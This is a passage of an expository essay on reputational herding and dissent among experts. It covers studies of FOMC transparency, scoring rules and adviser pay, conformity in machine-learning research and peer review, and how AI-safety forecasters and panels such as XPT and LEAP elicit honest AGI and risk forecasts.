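Meade and Stasavage made this comparison for 1989 to 1997 in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others then gave their views. After 1993, they were less likely to voice disagreement with him, even after allowing for the state of the economy. Their votes, which the committee published throughout, did not change in the same way, so it is less likely that members had come to agree with Greenspan more often. Members also became less likely to object aloud and then vote with him, as one would expect if they now avoided putting on the record objections they didn't mean to press.

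Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of publicity as well as harm. They expected it to make members prepare more thoroughly, for the same reason that Holmström's young manager works hard. They worried that comparing the years before and after 1993 would also pick up other changes, such as those in the economy, so they compared members who had little experience of monetary policy with those who had more, as Hong and colleagues had done with stock analysts. They used software to sort the words in the transcripts into topics and measure how much each member spoke about each one.

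The committee's meetings have two main parts. Members first present their views of the economy, which they have had weeks to prepare. They then discuss policy, starting from the chairman's proposal, and have to respond to what others say. After 1993, compared with experienced members, newcomers cited more figures and covered more topics in the first part. In the policy discussion, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language that usually goes with dissent. Publicity seems to have made them better prepared and more conformist.

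To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how far other members took up the topics each member raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. But a member can influence what a committee discusses without improving its decisions, so this doesn't show whether publication led to better interest-rate decisions.

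Members could also have moved their disagreements out of the recorded meetings. Greenspan used to visit the other governors in their offices before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. These conversations probably don't explain the findings, because the results were stronger when Hansen and colleagues looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, most of whom worked far from Washington.

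In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes studied the same problem in a laboratory. Members of small committees received private evidence, discussed it and voted, and the experimenters varied how much of this outsiders could see. Publicity made the committees worse at combining their evidence, both in discussion and in voting, although members revealed more than the theory predicted. This supports the finding on conformity without the complications of a changing economy. However, the experimenters gave participants their evidence, so the experiment could not test whether publicity makes people prepare better.

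Outsiders can see an expert's actions, their results, or both. Andrea Prat argued in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) that seeing the actions can be harmful even when seeing the results is not. In the opening example, the analyst's reputation would fall from 50% to 34% as soon as she reported her bad news, before anyone knew whether she was right. An expert whose actions are visible has a reason to do what people expect an able expert to do, whatever her own evidence shows. If clients could see only the results, she would gain nothing by matching their expectations.

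This suggests that outsiders should see as much as possible about results, but better information about results can also silence a cautious expert. In Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), *Endogenous Vindication*, an expert decides whether to approve a project, which succeeds only if it is sound and the client carries it out well. Suppose half of experts are able, and 90% of the projects they approve are sound, compared with 60% for other experts. If clients carry out sound projects successfully only half the time, a failure lowers the expert's reputation, meaning the estimated chance that she is able, from 50% to 44%, because poor execution may be to blame. If clients succeed with 90% of sound projects, a failure lowers her reputation to 29%. An expert who dislikes risk to her income may then stop approving projects, even though clients have become better at carrying them out.

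The public can't hold officials to account for arguments made in private, so officials have less reason to prepare. Judging by evidence from the Federal Reserve, this loss of accountability may be as large as the gain in frankness.

### Paying for accuracy

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for paying a forecaster so that she expects to earn the most when she reports the probability she believes. One such rule pays the stock analyst $100 minus $100 times the squared gap between her probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the company meets its target and 0 if it misses. She believes the company has a 63% chance of meeting its target. If she reports 63%, she gets $86.31 if the company meets its target and $60.31 if it misses, or $76.69 on average. If she reports 80%, she gets $96 or $36, which averages $73.80, and reporting 40% would average $71.40.

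The rule works perfectly only if she cares about nothing but her pay. Publishing 80% costs her $2.89 in expected pay, but in the opening example it also protected an average of 16 points of reputation. If each point is worth more than about 18 cents to her, she will still publish 80%. An employer can increase the payment, but it might have to be very large for an expert with a long career ahead of her.

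A prize for the best score creates the same pressure to exaggerate as other contests, even though the score itself rewards honesty. Suppose the analyst has one rival, who also believes 63% and reports it. If she reports 63% too, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If she reports 64%, she scores better whenever the company meets its target, so her chance of winning rises to 63%. Her rival can respond with 65%, and neither has a reason to stop before 100%, so both end up reporting certainty about something they consider only somewhat likely. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to outscore each other generally report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

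In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Jens Witkowski and co-authors found a way to keep a single prize without this problem. The organiser awards it by a lottery in which a better score improves a forecaster's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. With two forecasters, each one's chance is 50% plus half the difference between their scores, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The analyst's chance rises linearly with her own score, so the report that maximises her expected score also maximises her chance of the prize. Against a rival who reports 100%, she has a 57% chance of winning if she honestly reports 63%, but only 50% if she also reports 100%.

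The drawback is that the winner is often just lucky. In this example, an honest forecaster would lose 43% of the time to one who exaggerates. Witkowski and his co-authors reduce the role of luck by holding a separate lottery for each of many questions and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With 100 unrelated questions like this one, the honest forecaster would win about 92% of the time. A contest about next year's economy has far fewer unrelated questions, since one recession can determine the answers to most of them.

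### Paying for failure

An expert who can avoid a test by recommending nothing needs a different kind of reward. Lukyanov and Vlasova's earlier adviser gained 14 points of reputation if a risky recommendation succeeded and lost 33 if it failed, so she recommended a risk only if she was at least 70% sure of success. Suppose her firm wants to hear about projects that she thinks have a 60% chance of success. It can't see how confident she is, but it can pay her based on the outcome, most obviously with a bonus for success.

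Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, show that it is cheaper to pay an adviser when a project fails than when it succeeds. Suppose a point of reputation is worth $1,000 to her and the gains and losses stay the same. An adviser who is 60% sure expects to lose 4.8 points by recommending the project, so the firm has to offer her $4,800 on average. Either a bonus of $8,000 after a success or a payment of $12,000 after a failure would provide that average.

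The firm must also make these payments to advisers who are much more than 60% confident. If their confidence is evenly spread between 60% and 90%, three-quarters of the recommended projects will succeed. The success bonus then costs an average of $6,000 per recommendation, while the payment after failure costs only $3,000. Most of the success bonus goes to advisers who would have recommended their projects anyway, whereas failures are more common among the doubtful projects that the firm is trying to get advisers to recommend. A guarantee that the adviser will keep her job, or a promise to judge her on whether the recommendation was reasonable when she made it, would have the same effect as a cash payment.

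The firm should still leave the adviser with some caution. To remove all of it, the firm would have to pay her to propose even projects on which it expects only to break even, so it would lose money on them after paying her.

Another option is a confidential review. If outsiders learn that a reviewer inside the firm stopped an adviser's bad project, her reputation suffers as much as if the project had failed. If they can't distinguish a stopped project from one she never proposed, the review protects her, and the firm can pay her less. But in Liu and Sanyal (2011), *When Second Opinions Hurt*, this kind of protection leads less informed experts to recommend reform more often. The expert knows whether he is well informed, and his client may cancel a reform if early news about it is bad. Some good reforms also get cancelled, so a cancellation hurts him less than a public failure would. As a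 result, the client can end up worse off than without the early news.

These results are theoretical and depend on advisers being too cautious to begin with. Lukyanov and colleagues note that advisers who privately know their own ability may instead take too many risks, in which case paying for failure would make matters worse. The adviser in their model also receives her evidence without effort, whereas a real adviser who expects compensation for a failed project has less reason to spend a week calling suppliers before she recommends it.

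### When nobody will learn the answer

Scoring rules and payments after failure both require somebody to find out what happened. For some questions the answer will come too late to pay anyone, or never. For example, nobody can observe how many people would have died in an epidemic under a policy that the government didn't adopt. For such questions, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that organisers pay forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If a forecaster expects the others to be well informed and to do their best, her own best estimate should be a good guide to theirs. Organisers of tournaments on the long-term risks of AI have since used this method.

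Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid by a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people who had no reward for accuracy. Karger and colleagues then asked experienced forecasters to use the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19.

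The method has the same form as Keynes's newspaper competition, and in theory it can go badly wrong. The economist whose honest growth forecast is 3% when the general expectation is 2% expects other economists' evidence to average 3%. If they forecast honestly, they will go halfway from 2% to what their evidence shows, so she expects their forecasts to average 2.5%. If she is paid for predicting those forecasts, she will say 2.5%, the same figure she published to protect her reputation with trusting clients. But if the others reason as she does, she should expect their answers to average 2.25% and say that instead. Forecasters have a reason to keep moving closer to 2% until they all say 2%, and their forecasts then contain no private evidence.

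The test results suggest that real forecasters don't follow this reasoning very far. They may find it easier to work out what is true than to predict what others will say about what others will say. Much of their evidence may also be public, and a forecaster loses nothing by using a fact she expects the others to find too. The risk is greatest for someone like the stock analyst, who learned something from her calls to the suppliers that no other forecaster knew, because reciprocal scoring would reward her for leaving it out.

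## Do careers in machine learning reward conformity or dissent?

Machine learning researchers often claim that a new method improves a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If they release their code, other people can rerun the test within weeks, which can expose an exaggerated score or show that a researcher who contradicted the consensus was right. It takes longer to judge a choice of research direction. A doctoral student who spends four years on an unfashionable method may not learn whether she chose well until long after she has applied for jobs.

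Suppose researchers think there is an 80% chance that the popular direction is better, but a student has private evidence against it. If employers judge her as the client judged the stock analyst in the opening example, choosing the unpopular direction lowers her reputation from 50% to 34%. The analyst could recover at the end of the year if she turned out to be right, but the student has to find a job before anyone knows which direction is better. Even if she were certain the majority was wrong but couldn't yet prove it, she would do better to join them and stay at 50%.

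Benchmarks can also encourage conformity, because researchers have to agree on what to measure. In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three participants who worked on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best existing models. Researchers in some other parts of computer science did not feel this pressure. Three people are a tiny sample, and reviewers have a good reason to ask for these comparisons, since a score means little without them.

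### What researchers think their colleagues think

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 NLP researchers whether they agreed with statements about their field and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The first five rows of the table show some of the largest gaps between actual and predicted agreement.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
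|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods with more data and computing power will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
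| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

A researcher who doubted that scaling was enough might have kept quiet because she believed that about half of her colleagues disagreed with her, when only 17% did. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who are critical of the field's scientific standards may be less likely to say so in public. They also worry that young researchers may avoid topics they consider important because they expect reviewers not to value such work.

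Concern for reputation can make people hide an opinion that most of their colleagues share, but only if they misjudge what their colleagues think. People can also make that mistake when no one is hiding anything, for example because a few enthusiasts dominate the discussion on social media. The survey had no questions about whether respondents had kept quiet or changed their research topic.

Some of the gaps may also come from guesswork. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues counted each as its midpoint. People choosing at random would have averaged 50%, and so would have appeared to overestimate support for scaling by 33 points. In all five large gaps in the table, respondents erred toward 50%, and the statement they estimated most accurately had a true figure of 51%.

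Guesswork cannot explain every error, however. Respondents seem to have underestimated how many colleagues shared certain doubts about the direction of the field. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, but the average guess of that share was at least 12 points lower. Half also thought that most recent research on explainable models was on the wrong track, but the average guess was 36%.

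Only about 5% of eligible researchers responded, and 37% of the respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Most respondents worked in universities, where 82% thought private companies had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% in industry. If critics were more willing to take part, the guesses may have been closer to the views of the whole field than the table suggests.

These results are dated because the survey took place before ChatGPT's release. Doubts about scaling were still common in a later survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). TechSpot reported that 76% of 475 researchers thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions about, and AAAI (2025) warns of the resulting bias when discussing one theme that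 only 31% chose. The result also concerns respondents' own views, so it cannot show whether they misjudged each other's.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did ask experts to guess their peers' answers, and they made much smaller errors. The question was what percentage of citizens would believe, ten years after the first digital mind is created, that digital minds exist. AI research and policy experts guessed that their peers' median answer would be 53.9%. It was 57.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But few careers depend on this question, and the actual median was again close to 50%.

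Researchers' opinions about language models also need not determine what they study. *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025) found that only 29% of 303 researchers from NLP and related fields considered current language systems intelligent. A researcher who doesn't consider these systems intelligent can still think they are the most useful thing to work on.

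### Why did so many researchers turn to language models?

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted the topics of 80,814 papers accepted by five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or from less than 4% of all papers in 2022 to 19% in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Research on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, grew more steadily.

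Other studies find that research has become more concentrated. According to *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), topics' shares of AI research became more equal until about 2012 and then less equal, perhaps because of the rise of deep learning. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that the variety of topics in physics and mathematics barely changed after 2022, but describes computer science as coalescing around deep learning and generative AI.

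Other subjects did not necessarily shrink. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the number of papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,100 in 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences, found growth in research on both safety and AI agents.

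Reputational herding could produce a rush like this, but so could real evidence that language models work. Once ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, everyone could see what it could do, and even researchers with no careers to protect would have had good reason to switch. The number of papers nearly tripled in 2023. That timing fits a response to real evidence, but it doesn't rule out herding, because a single piece of public news can also set off imitation.

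Shared tools are another possible reason. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that the variety of AI research had stagnated even before the recent rush. They note that graphics chips developed for video games happened to suit deep learning. Its success then attracted investment in data and computing equipment, which made it still easier to work on. They also describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers improve the dominant technology even when society would benefit from preserving an alternative. A researcher who does so collects only part of that benefit, so she has a reason to follow the majority even if nobody is judging her ability.

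Computing costs can push researchers toward conformity or dissent. Few universities can afford to train a large language model, but testing an existing one is much cheaper, which may have drawn researchers to studying these models. High costs can also make researchers less conventional. One NLP researcher interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* looked for problems that the leaderboards neglected instead of competing on crowded benchmarks.

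Hiring could have the same effect as reputational herding. Companies that build language models need people who understand them, so a student may choose the subject to get a job. She would have this career motive even if employers already knew exactly how able she was. Klinger and colleagues found that research involving private companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, so the companies' needs may also shape what academics study.

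Some researchers report career pressure. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), a survey in a neighbouring field, found that 58% of respondents felt pressure to link their research to generative AI or work with AI researchers to stay relevant, progress in the field or secure funding. One respondent wrote that anyone who left generative AI out of a project proposal would be irrelevant. This is more direct evidence than a count of papers, but the survey question combines reputation with money. If a funder wants research on generative AI, applicants have a reason to propose it regardless of what anyone thinks of their ability.

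### What do reviewers reward?

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews and decisions, so outsiders can study which papers it accepts. Reviewers score each paper, and an area chair decides borderline cases. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared ten fast-growing new topics, such as mathematical reasoning in language models, with ten older topics that were growing slowly or shrinking.

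| | New topics | Older topics | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in 2025 | 40.5% | 27.5% | 32.2% |
| Accepted in 2026 | 32.5% | 24.6% | 28.5% |

Suppose a student submits four papers, each with the average chance of acceptance for its topic in 2026. Assuming the decisions are independent, the chance that all four will be rejected is 21% if she works on the new topics and 32% if she works on the older ones. Luck also has a large effect on individual papers. According to *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025), in two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading conference, 16–23% of papers could have been accepted or rejected depending on which group reviewed them.

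The new topics in this comparison were already popular, so their higher acceptance rates reflect a reward for joining a trend early rather than for opposing the consensus. The advantage also shrank as more people joined. The new topics' acceptance rate was 8.3 percentage points above average in 2025 but only 4 points above in 2026, while submissions on one of them, test-time scaling (giving a model more computing time to answer), rose from 34 to 323. Dissent likewise became less profitable as more people tried it in the forecasting contest with a shared prize. But Xu and colleagues chose the topics partly for their growth in 2026. If researchers moved to topics that had been unusually successful the year before, some of the decline may only be a return to normal.

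Papers on new topics may also have been better. In 2025 their median review score was 5.46, compared with 4.97 for older topics. In 2026 the medians were almost the same, at 4.29 and 4.22, but the acceptance rates differed by 8 percentage points. The area chairs may have favoured fashionable work, but they may also have learned something from the written reviews that the scores left out. Xu and colleagues say their data cannot identify the cause.

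Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied whether ICLR's reviewers favour papers that go on to change the direction of research. Huang used the citation network to measure how far the work that built on each paper had moved from the work the paper drew on. Review scores had almost no correlation with this measure, and accepted papers scored no higher on it than rejected ones. On average, reviewers did not penalise this kind of originality. But 71% of rejected papers never appeared anywhere else, so the comparison leaves out any unusual ideas that their authors abandoned after rejection.

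Huang also concludes that reviewers overrate fashionable topics, such as text-to-video generation, and underrate niche topics and papers that connect separate topics. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Huang subtracts each paper's percentile for review scores from its percentile for later influence. Because the two are unrelated, a group of papers at the 65th percentile for influence would look underrated by 15 points even if reviewers gave it average scores, and 15 points is the gap Huang found for papers that connect topics. Papers on a crowded topic may also get a low influence score because the work that follows them is about the same subject.

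Reviewers may mark down unusual work because they don't understand it. Xu and colleagues report that in 2023 the main NLP conference, ACL, took care to match reviewers with the kinds of contribution they were judging. Unconventional contributions had earlier been at a disadvantage, but that year the difference was in their favour. If the matching caused that change, at least some of the earlier disadvantage came from the choice of reviewers rather than from a consensus across the field.

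In some fields, following a fashion can count against a paper. Researchers in human-computer interaction, interviewed for *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026), said that hype made reviewers suspicious of claims about AI. But two senior researchers also worried that junior reviewers dismissed other methods by saying that a language model could do the same job. Different reviewers could therefore penalise an author in this field for using a language model or for not using one.

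An author's institution may also affect how much risk she can take. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found that ICLR accepted borderline papers 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points less often if none of their authors came from a top-25 institution. The difference arose mainly in the final decisions, not in the reviewers' scores. This difference is smaller than the gap between new and older topics, but it suggests researchers at less famous institutions get less benefit of the doubt.

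Using AI to review papers could make unusual topics riskier. At every conference studied in *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), a GPT-based system's top-ranked papers were more similar to other papers at the same conference than human reviewers' top-ranked papers were.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Huang analyses negative results separately, so their figures don't show how reviewers treat papers reporting that an idea failed. If such papers are hard to publish, a popular method can look better than it is even if nobody hides an opinion. Suppose 20 groups test a method that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a misleading positive result. There is a 64% chance that at least one group will get one, and readers may never hear about the others. However, researchers do publish work on the weaknesses of popular systems, and *LLLMs* (2025) tracks the literature on the limitations of language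 models.

### Does it pay to stand out?

A researcher who starts a new topic is betting that others will take it up. *Triadic Novelty* (2025), a citation study that isn't specific to machine learning, found no significant relationship between introducing new topics and how many citations a paper received over five years. Citations seemed to rise only when many others took up the topic, but this pattern wasn't statistically significant either. Starting a new topic makes most sense for someone who needs a famous paper to get a job. Combining existing ideas in unusual ways has a better record. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) cites an earlier finding that papers that did this were more likely to become highly influential.

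Unusual work can also attract attention sooner. *Paper Espresso* (2026) found that papers with unexpected combinations of topics received more engagement from the research community. Papers on agents that operate computers scored 38 on its measure, compared with a median of 14. But these agents are usually built on language models, so the papers stood out within the most popular subject. Readers may also have been interested because the systems were useful, in which case the attention would reward good judgement as much as a wish to be different.

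Best-paper awards resemble the contests in which only the winner benefits. Huang lists 27 winners at ICLR between 2021 and 2025, about one for every 350 accepted papers. A researcher can win without breaking with the past, by developing a popular idea especially well. Two winning papers on diffusion models were only at the 26th and 8th percentiles on Huang's measure, because later research stayed close to the work they had built on.

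People can get attention by praising language models or by criticising them. Some researchers interviewed about human-computer interaction worried that authors sought attention by exaggerating what AI could do. Philip Resnik criticised the field's direction in a keynote at ACL's annual meeting in July 2026. Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* (2026) reports his argument that the commercial success of language models had thrown computational linguistics out of balance, which he called a "success catastrophe". An invitation to give a keynote shows that the field will listen to criticism from an established researcher, but a student might not get the same hearing.

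Public criticism isn't necessarily anti-herding, since the critics may believe what they say and may not be in the minority. In 2022, The Decoder reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Meta's AI chief, Yann LeCun, both doubted that scaling alone was the right approach. Most respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey that year had similar doubts.

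## Do careers in AI safety and AI forecasting reward conformity or dissent?

People who work on AI safety try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Many of their choices depend on forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. AGI roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual job as well as a skilled person, and people in the field call a forecast of its arrival a timeline. Other researchers can quickly check a benchmark score, but they may not find out whether these forecasts were right until after the forecaster has retired, if ever.

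### Forecasts that outlast the forecaster

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

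Nobody will be left to compare these forecasts if humanity dies out, and its survival would be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose an evaluator in 2100 starts out thinking the two figures are equally likely to be right. The experts' figure implied a 97% chance of survival and the other implied 99.6%, so seeing humanity survive lowers her belief in the experts' figure from 50% to 49.3%.

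Earlier events could settle the disagreement if the two sides had different expectations about them. Karger described a later project that looked for such events with 22 people, some of whom put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the rest at about 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the question and named developments before 2030 that would change their minds. The best of these would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

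An evaluator could also trust whoever has been right about the recent past. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the XPT's participants on the first 38 questions with known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 25% to what happened, compared with 10% for superforecasters. That is a reason to listen to the experts about the speed of progress, but it doesn't show that they are right about the danger.

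Someone who makes an unpopular forecast about 2100 can't wait for the outcome to restore her reputation, as a stock analyst can. Employers, funders and journalists have to judge such a forecast by how plausible it sounds and whether people they respect agree with it.

What counts as the consensus depends on who is judging. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields, the median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Respondents also gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. The XPT's superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1%. The two questions differ, since people could survive a loss of control, but a researcher who publishes an estimate of 5% may look complacent to the first group and alarmist to the second. A researcher whose pessimism shocks the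 public may also just be agreeing with her colleagues.

### The reward for a striking forecast

Public attention encourages bolder forecasts. The contest for publicity that Laster and colleagues described can't be decided until the outcome is known, which for forecasts about 2100 will be too late to benefit today's forecasters. Under their Rolodex hypothesis, however, journalists would reward a forecaster for being known for an extreme view and sticking to it, whether or not she is ever proved right.

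Some of the XPT's results are consistent with a pull towards extremes. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they face less risk of embarrassing feedback. Publicity is a less likely explanation, because one participant remembered teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames" in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

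The pattern could also reflect sincere views, since people can agree about the next five years and disagree about the following seventy. In Karger's project with 22 people, both sides thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since over the next thousand years the worried group saw a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe and the sceptics a 30% chance.

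People who publish AGI timelines under their own names don't seem to always revise them in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks such forecasts from 2023 to 2026. Forecasters moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024. Only one did so in 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed scenarios, has promised regular revisions and reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

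This counts against the Rolodex hypothesis for these forecasters. It also differs from Prendergast and Stole's prediction that people whose answers nobody can check will avoid contradicting themselves. One reason may be that this community admires people who change their minds, so revising a forecast can improve a forecaster's reputation. The forecasts moved in the same direction at the same time, but this is weak evidence of herding because all the forecasters were watching the same new AI models.

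### Whose timelines do people rely on?

Forecasters can repeat one another even if they don't care about their reputations. Suppose Maya's analysis points to AGI in 2040. Tom's points to 2030, but he respects Maya and publishes 2035. Lena's analysis also points to 2030. She treats the two published dates and her own as three independent estimates, averages them and gets 2035. If Tom had published what his own analysis showed, she would have got 2033. Without knowing it, Lena has given Maya's analysis half the weight in her answer instead of a third.

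As a remedy, Sam Clarke proposed in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022) that forecasters say how much of a predicted date comes from their own work and whose judgement supplied the rest. Clarke also asked readers whom they relied on most, second most and third most. Answers came from 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, where people in AI safety discuss their work.

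The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which was then one of the field's largest funders. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions, so someone who consulted all three would have had fewer than three independent opinions.

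Karnofsky also worked at Open Philanthropy. People hoping for grants may have had a reason to agree with its staff, but they also had a good reason to rely on Cotra, who had published one of the most detailed analyses of the question. The survey didn't record respondents' reasons. Its sample was small and self-selected, and respondents may have exaggerated their independence, because the community respects people who have worked out their own view. One reader of the results admitted that even opinions that felt independent were strongly influenced by dates heard from Cotra and Kokotajlo.

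Some forecasters now try to limit this kind of copying. In *Broad timelines*, an online discussion of when powerful AI will arrive, one forecaster gives probabilities that are closer to a personal view than to an overall belief, "to avoid deference cascades". Taking other people's views into account would make the forecast a little later and less certain. In the example, Tom would be doing something similar if he published 2030. To an outsider this would look like anti-herding, but readers who know that the number mainly reflects Tom's own view can combine it with other people's forecasts without counting Maya's twice.

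### How the forecasting panels try to get honest answers

Two large panels have tried to reduce these pressures. The second is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys, in which 339 experts took part.

| | XPT | LEAP | Public forecasts |
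|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Mostly anonymous usernames, by one participant's account | Reports quote experts' reasons without naming them | The forecaster's own name |
| Rewards | Bonuses for accuracy, persuasive arguments and predicting other people's forecasts | $2,000 a year for experts, plus prizes for accuracy and good explanations | Attention, and sometimes a career or business that depends on the subject |
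| Other people's answers | Hidden at first, then shared within and between teams | Published after each survey | Always visible |

In the XPT, participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of experts or of superforecasters, joined mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had said. The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

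That would not work for questions about 2100. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock had argued that tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback comes so slowly. They recommended reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The XPT used this method but, as a useful precaution, had participants give their own estimate of each long-term risk, with no reward for accuracy, before separately predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The reward for agreement therefore applied only to the predictions, and the institute's report relied mainly on people's own estimates.

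The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This could be because low estimates were more common, not because they were more accurate. Suppose 70 people think a risk is 1%, 30 think it is 20%, and everyone assumes that others think as they do. The 70 will predict the median answer perfectly and the 30 will be far off, whoever is right about the risk. Karger and colleagues did find that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

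Few participants changed their minds in four months, although they could see each other's forecasts and earn money by persuading each other. If they had wanted to match the majority, or had treated other people's forecasts as strong evidence, their estimates would have converged. But most were anonymous to each other, so reputation had little chance to influence them. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their minds much either.

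LEAP's experts also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts were all repeating a consensus, differences between them would account for almost none of the variation. The results don't seem to be driven by one community either. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has done much to promote AI safety, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, and correcting for this barely changed the overall forecasts.

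Some of LEAP's questions ask for predictions about the panel itself. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, pointed out this mistake. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to report it even if it doesn't. Her correct answer is 17%. If she thought the chance was 60%, she should answer 52%. Both answers are closer to 50% than her own forecasts, even if nobody wants to conform.

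The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording, including in *Introducing LEAP*, but kept the question because it can be scored in 2030. It also maintained that the error did not affect its main findings.

The survey of April and May 2026 asked about AGI in a similar way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert expected agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks her colleagues will need five years to admit it should also answer 2050.

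The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. The superforecasters could have read the experts' earlier answers and moved towards them, but they had also seen nine more months of AI progress, and we can't use these averages to tell the two explanations apart.

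### Why do laboratory leaders expect AGI sooner?

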